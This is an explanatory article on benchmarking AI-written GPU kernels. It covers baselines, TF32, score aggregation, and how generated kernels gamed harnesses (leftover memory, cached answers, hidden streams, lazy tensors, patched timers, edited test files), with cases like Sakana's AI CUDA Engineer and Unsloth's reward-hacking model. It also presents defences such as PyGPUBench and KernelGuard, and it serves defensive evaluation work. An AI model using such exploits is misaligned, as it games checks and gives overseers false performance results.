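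Searching through many candidates makes small measured speedups less reliable. If a system tries 1,000 candidates that are all as fast as the reference, and its measured speedups have a random error of 2%, the best candidate will typically appear about 6% faster. Timing that candidate again and using only the new measurements removes this bias. If the new runs alternate between the candidate and the reference, gradual changes in the processor's clock speed will also affect both about equally.

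Small timing errors also affect benchmark scores, because the usual version of fast_p counts any correct kernel with a measured speedup above 1. A candidate that just calls the same PyTorch routine as the reference has a true speedup of about 1, so random variation alone would push its measured speedup above 1 about half the time.

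## Faster than what, and how are speedups combined into a score?

A speedup compares two running times, so it depends on the baseline as much as on the candidate. One KernelBench task computes the activation function GELU from a seven-step formula. PyTorch ran a separate kernel for each step. GPT-5.5 fused all seven into one kernel, and Zhang and colleagues measured a speedup of 8.5. But PyTorch also has a compiler that merges such steps automatically, and the same kernel would probably have had a much smaller speedup over compiled PyTorch.

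### Possible baselines

PyTorch normally runs in *eager mode*, launching a ready-made kernel for each operation as soon as Python reaches that line. KernelBench uses eager mode as its main baseline. PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, examines the whole computation first and can fuse several operations into one kernel. KernelBench excludes compilation time from its measurements. A harness can also compare the candidate with a vendor library, an expert's kernel, or the fastest of several programs. For ordinary software, the baseline may be a human engineer's patch.

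Eager mode is easy to beat on GELU but hard on matrix multiplication, because it runs matrix multiplication as a single cuBLAS kernel. *KernelZero* (2026), which describes a model trained to write kernels, points out that many Level 2 tasks contain matrix multiplications or convolutions. A generated CUDA kernel rarely beats PyTorch on these tasks unless it calls the same libraries.

In February 2025, Ouyang and colleagues scored the same generated kernels against both versions of PyTorch. The table gives fast_1, the share of tasks on which the generated kernel was correct and faster than the baseline.

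| Model | Level 1, eager | Level 1, compiled | Level 2, eager | Level 2, compiled | Level 3, eager | Level 3, compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 38% | 36% | 37% | 2% | 2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 28% | 24% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 29% | 7% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 18% | 5% | 4% | 0% | 4% |

On Level 1, compiled PyTorch was often slower than eager PyTorch because compiled code adds overhead to every call and many of the original tasks took only microseconds. DeepSeek-R1's score was therefore three times as high against compiled PyTorch as against eager PyTorch, although at most 12% of its kernels can have beaten both.

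Scores also depended on the compiler's settings. Across five baseline configurations, o1's score on Level 3 ranged from 2% to 26%, and DeepSeek-R1's score on Level 2 ranged from 28% to 52%. These figures are now outdated because the models are old and the Stanford lab has enlarged the tasks. But a harness designer still has to choose a baseline, and two published scores are comparable only if they use the same one.

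Agarwal and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing each kernel with the fastest of three baselines: eager PyTorch, compiled PyTorch and a compiled time recorded earlier on the same hardware. The rule makes a large difference for embedding lookups, which fetch rows from a table in recommendation models. In one of their tests, eager PyTorch took 0.182 milliseconds and compiled PyTorch took 0.044. A kernel that took 0.09 milliseconds would be about twice as fast as eager PyTorch but about half as fast as compiled PyTorch.

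### Correct kernels that are slower than a library

*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared generated Triton kernels with cuBLAS called directly, without PyTorch's surrounding code. It also compared kernels with PyTorch's own operations and specialised CUDA kernels from vLLM. The agent Claude Code, using the model Claude Opus 4.6, had up to 30 minutes per task on an A100 GPU.

| Baseline | Tasks solved correctly | Average speedup |
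|---|---|---|
| PyTorch operations | 92% | 0.86 |
| vLLM kernels | 68% | 1.02 |
| cuBLAS routines | 94% | 0.51 |

The agent solved almost all the cuBLAS tasks, but its kernels took about twice as long to run as the library's. The vLLM tasks were harder to solve correctly, but the agent's correct kernels were about as fast as vLLM's.

A kernel can pass a correctness test and still be far too slow to use. *Correct but Slow* (Li, Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) studied 22 kernels written in Triton and TileLang, another language for GPU kernels. One TileLang kernel for layer normalization passed KernelBench's correctness check but ran more than 300 times slower than PyTorch.

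The slow normalization kernels mostly had faults that a programmer could fix, such as adding numbers one after another instead of in parallel, or converting between number formats unnecessarily. Convolutions and large matrix multiplications remained slower than the library even after such fixes. Li, Rathnasuriya and Yang attribute this to the code the compilers generate and to the limited range of settings that automatic tuning tries.

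The study recommends comparing a kernel's speed with both the library's speed and the hardware's theoretical limit. Together, these two checks flagged every slow kernel in the study, although 22 kernels are too few to show how common the problem is in generated code.

A larger benchmark, *KernelBenchX* (2026), found that 46.6% of correct kernels were slower than eager PyTorch. The share ranged from 18% on NVIDIA's A100 GPU to 76% on its L20, so a result on one GPU may not hold on another, even against the same baseline.

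### TF32

The speed of an fp32 baseline also depends on whether PyTorch uses TF32, a faster but less precise mode for multiplying fp32 matrices. TF32 runs on the specialised matrix units in NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, starting with the A100. It rounds each input to 19 bits, which keeps the range of fp32 but only about three significant digits. This mode can make large matrix products up to eight times as fast. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, but KernelBench's standard baseline leaves it off.

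Suppose a matrix product takes 4 milliseconds in ordinary fp32 and 1 millisecond with TF32. Two candidates both call the library, but only one turns on TF32:

| Candidate | Time | Speedup over fp32 baseline | Speedup over TF32 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library call with TF32 | 1 ms | 4 | 1 |
| Library call without TF32 | 4 ms | 1 | 0.25 |

With the fp32 baseline, the first candidate gets credit for changing a setting. With the TF32 baseline, the second looks slow because it left that setting unchanged. If each candidate and the baseline ran with the same setting, both candidates would have a speedup of 1.

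A TF32 baseline is fair only if a candidate that uses TF32 can pass the correctness test. In the original matrix multiplication with 131,072 products per entry, TF32 would cause a typical error of roughly 0.1. A tolerance of 0.001 allows an error of only about 0.01 for an entry of 10, so TF32 would fail. If all the inputs were between 0 and 1 instead, each entry would be about 32,768, the allowed error would be about 33, and TF32 should pass.

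The correctness test needs an accurate reference, so MLC's *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance* sets PyTorch's precision to "highest", which turns TF32 off. A harness may therefore need to run the reference in one precision mode to check the output and in another to time the baseline.

### From speedups to a score

After measuring a speedup for each task, the harness has to combine the results. The fast_p score is a simple count:

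fast_p = (tasks with a correct candidate and a speedup above p) / (all tasks)

With p = 0, this is the share of tasks solved correctly. A *geometric mean* instead multiplies n speedups together and takes the nth root.

Suppose a model attempts five tasks. Four candidates are correct, with speedups of 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 3.0. The fifth is wrong but appears 40 times as fast as the baseline. The table shows the scores when the harness rejects the fifth candidate and when it mistakenly accepts that candidate.

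| Score | Fifth candidate rejected | Fifth candidate accepted |
|---|---|---|
| fast_0 | 4/5 | 5/5 |
| fast_1 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Geometric mean of accepted candidates | 1.13 | 2.30 |
| Arithmetic mean of accepted candidates | 1.4 | 9.12 |

The first geometric mean is the fourth root of 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.2 × 3.0, which is about 1.13. The false accept doubles the geometric mean and multiplies the arithmetic mean by more than six, but it adds only one task to fast_1, however large the false speedup is.

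Adding tasks reduces the effect of a single mistake on the geometric mean much more than on the arithmetic mean. In a set of 100 tasks, the reported 374x speedup from GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut would raise the geometric mean by about 6% and add about 3.7 to the arithmetic mean.

The arithmetic mean of speedups can mislead even when all the measurements are right. If program A is twice as fast as program B on one task and half as fast on another, the mean of its speedups is 1.25. Using A as the baseline instead of B gives the same two speedups, so B also appears 25% faster than A. The geometric mean is 1 whichever program is the baseline.

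*LLM4LLM* (2026) lists arithmetic and geometric mean speedups for two kernel-writing systems on KernelBench's Level 2. KernelBlaster has an arithmetic mean of 10.2 and a geometric mean of 2.6, compared with 1.36 and 1.21 for AI CUDA Engineer. KernelBlaster's speedup is more than seven times as large as AI CUDA Engineer's by the arithmetic mean, but about twice as large by the geometric mean. A few very high speedups probably account for most of the difference between those two ratios.

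Neither mean gives the change in total running time. For example, B might take 10 milliseconds on each of two tasks, while A takes 5 on one and 20 on the other. The geometric mean of A's speedups over B is then 1, but A takes 25 milliseconds in total and B takes 20.

The fast_1 score counts a speedup of 1.001 the same as a speedup of 40. In *KernelBenchX*, the median speedup of correct kernels was 1.0008, so a tiny change in timing could have moved many of them across the threshold. Reporting fast_p for several values of p shows how many of the speedups are large.

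Scores also depend on the number of attempts. In *best-of-k* scoring, a model writes k candidates for each task and the harness keeps the fastest correct one. If each attempt has a 10% chance of beating the baseline, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five independent attempts beats it. A best-of-5 score therefore isn't comparable with a single-attempt score.

### Averages that leave out failures

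Many studies average speedups only over the tasks a model solved. For example, *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026), a test of a small model that runs on local hardware, reports a geometric mean over correct candidates alongside fast_1. Excluding failed tasks can raise a model's average if its correct code for them would have been slow, though the exclusion seems reasonable because a wrong program has no meaningful speedup.

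In the five-task example, suppose a second model solves only two tasks, with speedups of 1.2 and 3.0. Its geometric mean over solved tasks is 1.90, compared with 1.13 for the first model, which also solved two harder tasks. The second model scores higher even though it achieved nothing that the first didn't. The same bias explains why GPT-5.5's Level 1 average rose from 0.90 to 1.25 when Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance.

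*KernelGenBench* contains a more extreme case. With one attempt per task, the model MiniMax M-2.5 solved 2% of the 210 tasks and had an average speedup of 0.88. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 87% and averaged 0.78. Zang and colleagues warn against ranking systems by these averages, because each covers a different set of tasks.

*D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) counts every failed task as a speedup of 0.5. In the five-task example, the model that solved four tasks then scores 0.96 and the one that solved two scores 0.85, which restores the sensible order. But 0.5 is a choice, and it makes a correct kernel with a speedup of 0.3 score worse than a wrong one.

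Another option is to assume that a user would keep the reference whenever the candidate is wrong or slower. All such tasks then count as a speedup of 1, which gives both models in the example an average of 1.29. This measures the speed a user could gain from each model, but it doesn't show how often the candidates fail. Comparing two models only on tasks that both solved also removes the bias, but it ignores the other tasks.

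### What changed in KernelBench-Verified

Zhang and colleagues used KernelBench-Verified to measure how much the baseline and the correctness tests affect published results. They tested seven models in May 2026 on an NVIDIA H200. Each model got one prompt per task and no feedback, and the score used the fastest correct kernel out of five. The baseline was eager PyTorch with TF32 turned on, and every kernel had to pass the hidden tests.

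| Model | Tasks solved correctly | fast_1 | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 53.0% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 51.4% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 39.7% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 42.1% | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3% | 40.5% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 42.9% | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 40.9% | 0.47 |

The average speedup is the geometric mean over solved tasks. No model's average reached 1, overall or on any of the three levels. GPT-5.5's average was 1.43 with the standard fp32 baseline and correctness test, and fell to 0.88 after both were corrected.

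Their effects differed by level:

| GPT-5.5's average speedup | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline and tests | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| After the first correction | 1.17 (hidden tests) | 0.88 (TF32) |
| After both corrections | 0.90 | 0.85 |

On Level 2, where most tasks contain a matrix multiplication or convolution, TF32 accounts for nearly all of the drop. The hidden tests matter more on Level 1, which includes simple operations such as ReLU that TF32 doesn't affect. The ReLU shortcut alone can account for more than a third of the 15% drop from the hidden tests.

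Zhang and colleagues found that the hidden tests caught a kernel on 35 of the 250 tasks, and that TF32 cut at least one model's speedup by half or more on 59. Six tasks (2.4%) were in both groups, 53 (21.2%) were only in the TF32 group, and 29 (11.6%) were only in the hidden-test group.

As a check, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in bf16, where PyTorch uses the matrix units by default. GPT-5.5's average on Level 2 was 1.63. Their explanation is that matrix products take about half as long in bf16 as in TF32, so moving data to and from memory takes up a larger share of the runtime. Fusing operations avoids some of that movement, so it gives a larger speedup.

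However, the comparison isn't fully controlled. The models wrote new kernels for bf16, the tolerance was ten times as large, and GPT-5.5 solved only 84.5% of the Level 2 tasks instead of 99%. Some of the improvement could come from leaving the unsolved tasks out of the average.

One of the paper's examples also suggests a problem with the TF32 comparison. The task is a matrix multiplication followed by four smaller steps. Zhang and colleagues estimate that PyTorch needs about 0.8 milliseconds for the multiplication and 0.15 for the other steps. Even if the fused kernel saved no time, its speedup should have been close to 1, but they measured 0.21, which means the kernel took about 4.5 milliseconds.

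A likely reason is that the candidate called cuBLAS with TF32 off while the baseline had it on, as in the second row of the earlier example. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' acknowledgement that their correction penalises models that leave matrix products to cuBLAS. If this mismatch happened often, the average of 0.88 partly measures whether the generated code turned TF32 on. A test with TF32 on for both programs would show how much of the loss remains.

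The eager-mode baseline favours the models. Zhang and colleagues expect that the kernels would look even slower against a compiled baseline on Levels 2 and 3, because the compiler already fuses operations. They didn't use one because `torch.compile` fails on some kinds of program and they wanted to correct the standard KernelBench protocol rather than replace it. They also note that they tested only one type of GPU, only inference (running a trained network), and only models without feedback.

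### Memory use

A kernel can gain speed by using more memory, for example by storing an extra copy of the data in a more convenient order. If it runs twice as fast but needs three times the memory, a large model may no longer fit on the GPU. Standard speed scores don't account for the extra memory.

KernelBench-Verified therefore records the peak memory PyTorch allocates during one run of the kernel. It found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had a higher peak than the reference. On Level 1, 82% of tasks had a kernel that used less memory than the reference, because a fused kernel doesn't have to store intermediate results. The share fell to 64% on Level 2 and 36% on Level 3.

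Memory and speed don't always trade off against each other. GPT-5.5's GELU kernel was 8.5 times as fast as the baseline and used about half the memory. Gemini 3 Flash's program for a three-layer network used 1.81 times as much memory as the reference and ran at about a quarter of its speed. The program stored the weight matrices in transposed form to speed up the network, but cuBLAS already handles transposed matrices efficiently, so the change saved no time.

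The memory measurement counts how much memory a kernel reserves but not how much data it moves, which usually affects speed more. It also covers only memory that PyTorch manages, so a kernel that requests memory directly from CUDA could use more than the harness records.

### Newer models and expert kernels

Stronger models have appeared since May 2026, and agents can now test and revise a kernel many times before submitting it. *D2K-Bench*, published in October 2026, gave agents up to 350 turns for each of 26 tasks on NVIDIA's B200. The tasks came from specialised software such as vLLM and FlashAttention, and each had an expert's kernel for comparison. The agents attempted the tasks both with and without a written explanation of the expert's design, but never saw the expert's code.

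Li, Jiang and colleagues use an unusual baseline: the first correct kernel that the model Claude Fable 5 produced for each task. For programs that solved every task, dividing two geometric means gives the average speedup of one program over the other. The published scores can therefore be converted to other baselines:

| Kernels | Speedup over PyTorch | Over Fable 5's first correct kernel | Over the expert |
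|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 42 | 2.33 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48 | 2.68 | 1.15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with design explained | 59 | 3.33 | 1.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 1.38 | 0.59 |

Without the explanation, GPT-6 Astra's kernels were 48 times as fast as PyTorch but only 15% faster than the expert's. Claude Opus 4.8's were 25 times as fast as PyTorch but much slower than the expert's. PyTorch is a particularly weak baseline here because Li, Jiang and colleagues chose tasks where experts had found ways to avoid much of the computation or data movement. The comparison with the expert is more informative for someone who could use the expert's kernel instead.

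In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) also compared AI-written kernels with expert work on the B200. They gave an agent running Claude Fable 5.1 an operation and an input shape and told it to write a kernel at least 1.2 times as fast as a baseline. For each shape, the baseline was the fastest correct kernel from several human-maintained open-source libraries. The agent had to build its own tests and was not allowed to read the baseline's code. Chen and colleagues then checked and timed the agent's kernels themselves.

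The agent's kernels were faster on 8 of 10 operations, with average speedups from 1.14 to 2.34. They were slower on the other two, including the forward pass of FlashAttention-4, where the average speedup was 0.77. Much of the progress came from newer models. In a separate test on 12 shapes with the same 24-hour limit, the average speedup over a set of strong existing kernels was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.67 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.18 for Fable 5.1.

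These results don't replace the 0.88 score from KernelBench-Verified, because the tasks, hardware and baselines differ. But they show that a score from single attempts in May 2026 is weak evidence of what current agents can achieve.

The comparison with libraries also favours the agent because each of its kernels has to be fast for only one input shape, while a library has to serve many users with different shapes. When Chen and colleagues asked Fable 5.1 to cover every listed shape of an operation in a single run, its average on the same 12 shapes fell from 1.18 to 0.71. The first figure is relevant to a user who always runs the same shape, and the second to a library maintainer looking for a replacement.

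## How has generated code passed without doing the work, and which checks stop it?

A harness usually runs the candidate on the same machine as its tests and timer, and often in the same program. A mistake in that program can let a candidate pass even when the inputs, tolerance and baseline are well chosen. In 2025 one company published its speedups before it found such a mistake.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

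In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced a system that turns PyTorch code into CUDA kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary search that writes 40 kernels for each task, in batches of four. Before each new batch, the system gives the language models up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness test, ordered from slowest to fastest. The researchers used all 250 KernelBench tasks, including those that METR had removed as defective.

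*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reported the company's claim that its kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times as fast. The median speedup in the company's paper was much smaller, at 1.34 over all 250 tasks and 1.52 over the 186 tasks where the kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch. Only four of the 11 tasks highlighted in the paper's tables have optimised kernels more than 10 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch.

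Sakana AI also released 30,615 of the system's kernels, including 17,481 that its harness had marked as correct, so other people could run them. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, one user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup. OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer found a subtle error in the company's code and pointed out that its two benchmark runs had given very different results, which should have been a warning.

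Within days the company published a correction saying that the system had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and that it could also exploit faults in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised and promised a revised paper. An amended version of the first paper credits a Twitter user, @main_horse, with helping to identify the exploit and says that it affected a small percentage of cases. In a Nikkei Asia report quoted in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha said preliminary results pointed to gains of 10% to 100%, or speedups of 1.1 to 2 times.

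The researchers had looked for such problems before the release by testing their fastest kernels on a range of inputs and checking the code for obvious tricks. Halfacree adds that they had thrown out some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

### What the revised evaluation changed

In Sakana AI's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a new version of the system on KernelBench's 200 Level 1 and Level 2 tasks. The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated.

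These figures can't be used to correct the February results directly, because the new system used newer language models and the earlier 1.34 and 1.52 were medians, which a few very large speedups hardly affect.

Nor does the fall show that cheating produced half of the speedup. The researchers excluded tasks for five reasons. Four concern the output and are modelled on METR's filters. For the fifth, they asked the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 whether the reference was inefficient or did redundant work. Counting the entries in their lists gives this breakdown:

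| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded only because of an inefficient reference | 10 | 52 |
| Excluded because of the output | 9 | 17 |
| Kept | 81 | 31 |

The filter removed 88 of the 200 tasks, 62 of them only because a language model judged the reference inefficient. A kernel that beats an inefficient reference may still do everything the task requires. The filter also raised Level 1's share of the tasks from half to 72%. Level 1 contains many single matrix multiplications and convolutions, on which PyTorch is hard to beat.

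Lange and colleagues print two kernels that they call "cheating", one of which had a speedup of 124 on a Level 2 task. That task averages a convolution's output over its channels, then applies softmax along the channel axis, which now has only one entry. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the final output is the same constant for every input, and the kernel just writes that constant. As with the KernelBench tasks that always return zero, the output is correct, so only a change to the task can stop this.

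The other kernel multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix and had a speedup of 51. It skips the multiplications by zero, as did the kernels that Ouyang and colleagues treated as a real improvement on the same task. This is a legitimate optimization, although the speedup mostly reflects a wasteful reference. If both kernels were in the 200-task run and the average is an ordinary mean, together they contributed about 0.9 of the 3.13 average.

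All four tasks that the February paper highlights with speedups above 10 are on the September list of excluded tasks. The most impressive figures in the amended paper may therefore be due more to the tasks than to the memory exploit.

The September paper also introduces a benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several input configurations and sets of initial values and measures running time in more than one way. It also covers the *backward pass*, which training uses to work out how to adjust a network's weights. On these tasks, the system's kernels reached speedups of up to 2.5 in the forward pass and less in the backward pass. Kernels for layer normalization and for a small linear layer lost speed on input shapes that the search had not used, while a kernel for part of the ResNet image classifier kept its advantage.

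### Leftover memory

Sakana AI's statements describe the memory exploit only in general terms, but they fit a common shortcut listed by the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab. In this shortcut, the kernel does nothing, and the harness reads the kernel's "output" from memory that still contains the reference implementation's answer.

A kernel that writes nothing can pass KernelBench's matrix multiplication test if its output memory already holds the right answer. Suppose the harness runs the reference, copies the answer to the CPU and releases the GPU memory. PyTorch keeps released memory for reuse without erasing it, so when the candidate requests space for its own 65,536 entries, PyTorch may provide the same block with the answer still in it.

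The same fault can also hide an unintentional bug. If a kernel launches only 128 of the 256 thread blocks it needs, it computes half of the output, and the leftover answer fills in the rest. The kernel passes and may look faster than a complete one, so an evolutionary search will build on it.

One remedy is for the harness to allocate the output itself, fill it with NaN and pass it to the candidate to write into. Any entry that the candidate misses stays NaN and fails the comparison at every tolerance. In KernelBench the candidate allocates its own output, so the harness can only overwrite recently released blocks, and the candidate may not receive one of them. Wafer clears PyTorch's store of released memory between timed runs, which makes old data less likely to hide a fault.

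Another remedy is to run the candidate before the reference, so that the answer does not exist yet. But a candidate that runs first can tamper with the inputs. If it sets matrix A to zero and returns zeros, the reference will also compute zeros, and the two outputs will match. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 235 kernel tasks from NVIDIA, protects against this by copying the inputs. The harness also needs new inputs for each test, because the answer from the previous test may still be in memory.

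A formal proof can rule out the problem without these precautions. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) requires a proof that the kernel gives the right output from every possible initial state of memory.

### Stored answers

A candidate can also do the work once, save the answer and return it on later calls. This makes it appear faster because harnesses often measure repeated calls with the same input. With KernelBench's original settings, the candidate could compute the answer during the three warm-up runs, and the 100 timed runs would then measure only the time to look it up. The candidate would still pass the correctness test, because it does the full calculation for each new input.

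*CUDA-L1* describes candidates that cached results and looked them up by the input's memory address. *RL Reward Hacking*, by Unsloth, a company that makes software for training language models, also lists caching among the tricks a model learned when its task was to write fast matrix multiplications.

The remedy is to change the input for every timed call, but it matters where the harness stores the new input. If each input has a new address, a candidate that caches answers by address has to do the full calculation, so the measured time is right. If the harness writes new numbers at the old address, the candidate very quickly returns an outdated answer. The harness catches this only if it checks the outputs of the timed runs, and many harnesses discard them.

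Rotating through a few sets of inputs, as Sul and Ré do to keep data out of the GPU's cache, does not stop generated code from reusing saved answers. With two sets, the code could save both answers during the warm-up runs and look them up from then on.

Even checking every output does not expose a stored answer on tasks like those METR removed because their outputs hardly change.

### Work that finishes after the clock stops

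Some candidates do all the work but leave part of it running when the harness records the end time, usually in an extra stream that KernelBench's original timer did not cover. In the *CUDA-L1* project, 82 of the 250 generated kernels did this, and the harness falsely reported an 18-fold overall speedup. The project tested every kernel on 1,000 random inputs, but no number of inputs could reveal the problem because the computation had finished by the time the harness compared the outputs.

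The project's fix makes the timer wait for every stream before recording the end time. A simple version synchronises the whole GPU before and after the run and reads the CPU's clock each time. This measurement includes launch overhead, which matters for very short kernels.

A harness can avoid some of this drawback by using both timers, calculating the speedup from the more precise one in the main stream and using the other only to check for large discrepancies. Wafer's harness similarly checks for extra streams by running each candidate several times and comparing the ratios of the running times.

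Synchronising the GPU waits only for work that is already in a queue. A candidate could get around this by starting a separate CPU thread that launches the kernel after the harness has found the queues empty. To catch this, the harness has to check the output as soon as the clock stops. If the kernel has not run yet, the output will be wrong.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) measures time in a way that the generated kernel cannot tamper with. It installs the kernel in a real AI framework, sends requests to a language model from another process, and measures how long the model takes to produce its first token (a word or part of a word) and each later one. If the kernel hides work in another stream, thread or process, that work either delays the response or finishes too late and corrupts it. A separate accuracy test checks for corrupted answers and should also catch results that the kernel has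 cached.

Such a test gives less information about the kernel's speed. If the kernel accounts for 5% of the response time and becomes twice as fast, the whole response becomes only 2.6% faster. Variation between runs could easily hide that gain. The test is therefore better for confirming that a large speedup is real than for ranking kernels that differ by a few percent.

### Results that do not exist yet

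A candidate can postpone the work by returning an object that resembles a tensor but computes its values only when something reads them. The timing runs never read the values, so they measure only the time taken to create the object. The correctness test does read the values when it compares them with the reference. This triggers the calculation, and the output is right.

PyTorch makes this possible by letting programmers define their own versions of the tensor class, called subclasses, and change what they do. A check that accepts any tensor will also accept a subclass. Lin and colleagues reject subclasses, so the candidate has to return an ordinary tensor. The harness can also confirm, before the clock stops, that the output has its own GPU memory of the right size. The fix in *CUDA-L1* does this by forcing the output to exist.

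This check has to be combined with the protection against leftover memory, because an ordinary tensor of the right size may still contain nothing the kernel computed.

### Timers and files that the candidate can change

A Python program can replace almost any function while it runs, so a candidate's file can replace the function that reads the timer with one that always returns a tiny number, or the comparison function with one that always reports a match. Unsloth saw a model edit the timing function during training.

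The harness can save the original functions before it loads the candidate and later check that they are still the same objects. Lin and colleagues include a check of the timing functions in their harness. However, a program can also change the code inside a function written in Python, which would then behave differently but still be the same object and pass the check. The candidate could also change the saved copies if it can find them, since they are in the same process.

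Agents that can edit files can pass more directly by changing the tests, the reference or the file that contains the score. Making these files read-only prevents this, as long as the agent lacks permission to make them writable again. It is safer to keep the grader's files where the agent cannot reach them and copy only the finished kernel into a clean environment for scoring.

Running the candidate in a separate process protects the grader's variables, just as a separate environment protects its files. The systems from Moore Threads and Union.ai already use separate processes so that a crash does not affect the next candidate. But if the timer runs in the candidate's process, the candidate can still change it, and the grader will receive a false time.

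### A harness built for hostile submissions

GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers that runs kernel-writing competitions, built its harness, *PyGPUBench*, assuming that a submission may cheat. The harness's documentation describes a conflict between security and accuracy. The timer would be safest in a separate process from the submission, but CUDA events, which can time very short kernels, work only in the process that runs the kernel.

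The compromise is to run the submission and the timer together in a new process, but to write the timer in compiled C++, which is harder for a submission to replace than a Python function. The submission and the timer still share memory, so a sophisticated attack remains possible.

The harness treats everything in Python as untrusted once the submission has started, so the original process never imports the submission or accepts results through Python. Instead, it creates a temporary file and passes the file's name to the new process. The harness removes that name from the file system before the submission runs, so that the submission can't open the file by name. The compiled code can still write to the file because it is already open. The original process reads the results when the test ends.

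*PyGPUBench* also tries to prevent a submission from starting work before the timer starts. It generates the inputs in advance and moves them to GPU memory that PyTorch does not manage, where the submission is unlikely to find them. Just before each run, it copies the inputs back to their original place. This leaves the data in the GPU's L2 cache, so the harness has to clear the cache before starting the timer. During that time, code left over from an earlier call could start work on the new inputs.

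To make such a head start useless, the harness leaves wrong numbers, which the documentation calls *canaries*, in less than 1% of the input and corrects them only after it has cleared the cache. In a matrix multiplication, every output entry depends on a whole row and a whole column, so even a few wrong numbers would make almost every entry computed early wrong. In an operation like ReLU, only the matching entries would be wrong, but the submission would have to read the whole input again to find them, which takes about as long as the operation itself.

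The harness launches a checking kernel immediately after the submission's kernel. If part of the work is still running in another stream, the checking kernel is likely to find unfinished entries. It checks the output blocks in random order, because with a fixed order a submission could finish the first blocks on time and fill in the later ones while the checker was still on the first.

These defences make the timing slightly less accurate. Correcting the canaries puts them in the cache, so the kernel can read up to 1% of its input faster than it should. For the matrix multiplication, that is at most 2.7 of the 268 megabytes of input. The checking kernel can slow the submission down, because its first blocks can start while the submission's last blocks are still running, and the two then compete for access to memory. GPU MODE expects this slowdown to be small but gives no measurement of it.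 It should matter most for very short kernels, because the overlap is a larger share of their running time.

In an earlier release of *PyGPUBench*, described on its package page, users had to supply a function that imported the submission. They were warned not to import it anywhere else in the test script, because even one such import would run untrusted code in the original process. In the repository version, users supply only the kernel's name, so they can't make this mistake.

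### What the defences leave open

The design of *PyGPUBench* relies on GPU MODE's assumption that a model looking for shortcuts is unlikely to write a compiled extension that attacks the harness at a low level. But a model that writes CUDA kernels already produces compiled extensions as a normal part of the task, so it only needs to be able to write the attack and to have learned to try. More capable models are more likely to meet both conditions. A timer outside the process would not depend on this assumption, but it would be less precise for short kernels.

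Protecting the harness also doesn't stop a kernel from recognising the test inputs or calling a forbidden library, because a kernel can do either in a secure harness and still be timed accurately.

Shortcuts are still common enough to affect results in recent projects. Lin and colleagues ran an optimising agent on their tasks to produce baseline kernels and flagged 14.5% of its submissions. They also dropped tasks whose ambiguous descriptions let the agent gain speed without writing a faster kernel. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab has seen new shortcuts appear after each fix to KernelBench, and it regards designing a score that resists deliberate manipulation as an unsolved problem.

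The largest set of figures comes from competitions in which people and their coding agents could read the evaluation code. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues added checks to three live contests for AMD kernels. The checks combine expert-written rules, a physical limit on how fast a kernel can run, and a language model that looks for new tricks and whose most confident findings can become rules. Hacks made up 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) before the change and 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) afterwards.

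The drop does not show how many cheating attempts the new checks stopped, because competitors may have stopped trying once they knew about the checks. Both figures leave out any shortcut that nobody had recognised. A contest ranks submissions by speed, so just one of those 40,998 using such a shortcut could have taken first place.

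## How is the use of a forbidden library detected?

A candidate can break the task's rules by delegation, which means handing the core computation to an existing library. This requires no tampering with the harness, and a stricter comparison of outputs can favour it. In one test, Li and colleagues multiplied matrices in four ways and compared the results with PyTorch's. Two versions used cuBLAS, one through PyTorch and one by calling it directly, and both matched exactly. Two hand-written kernels differed by up to about 0.00004, which is an ordinary rounding difference. A tight enough tolerance would therefore reject the hand-written kernels, while the library calls would pass even at a tolerance of zero.

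### When a library call is legitimate

In ordinary engineering, calling a library is often the best choice. An engineer who wants a faster network would usually keep cuBLAS for the large matrix multiplications and write custom kernels for the less compute-intensive steps around them. KernelBench's original prompt permits this by letting the model leave operators unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues also allow any programming library, including NVIDIA's CUTLASS.

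Developers who train a model to write kernels have a reason to be stricter about library calls. If a call earns the same reward as a custom kernel, the model can earn it without learning to write kernels. A library call also won't work on a new chip whose library lacks the operation.

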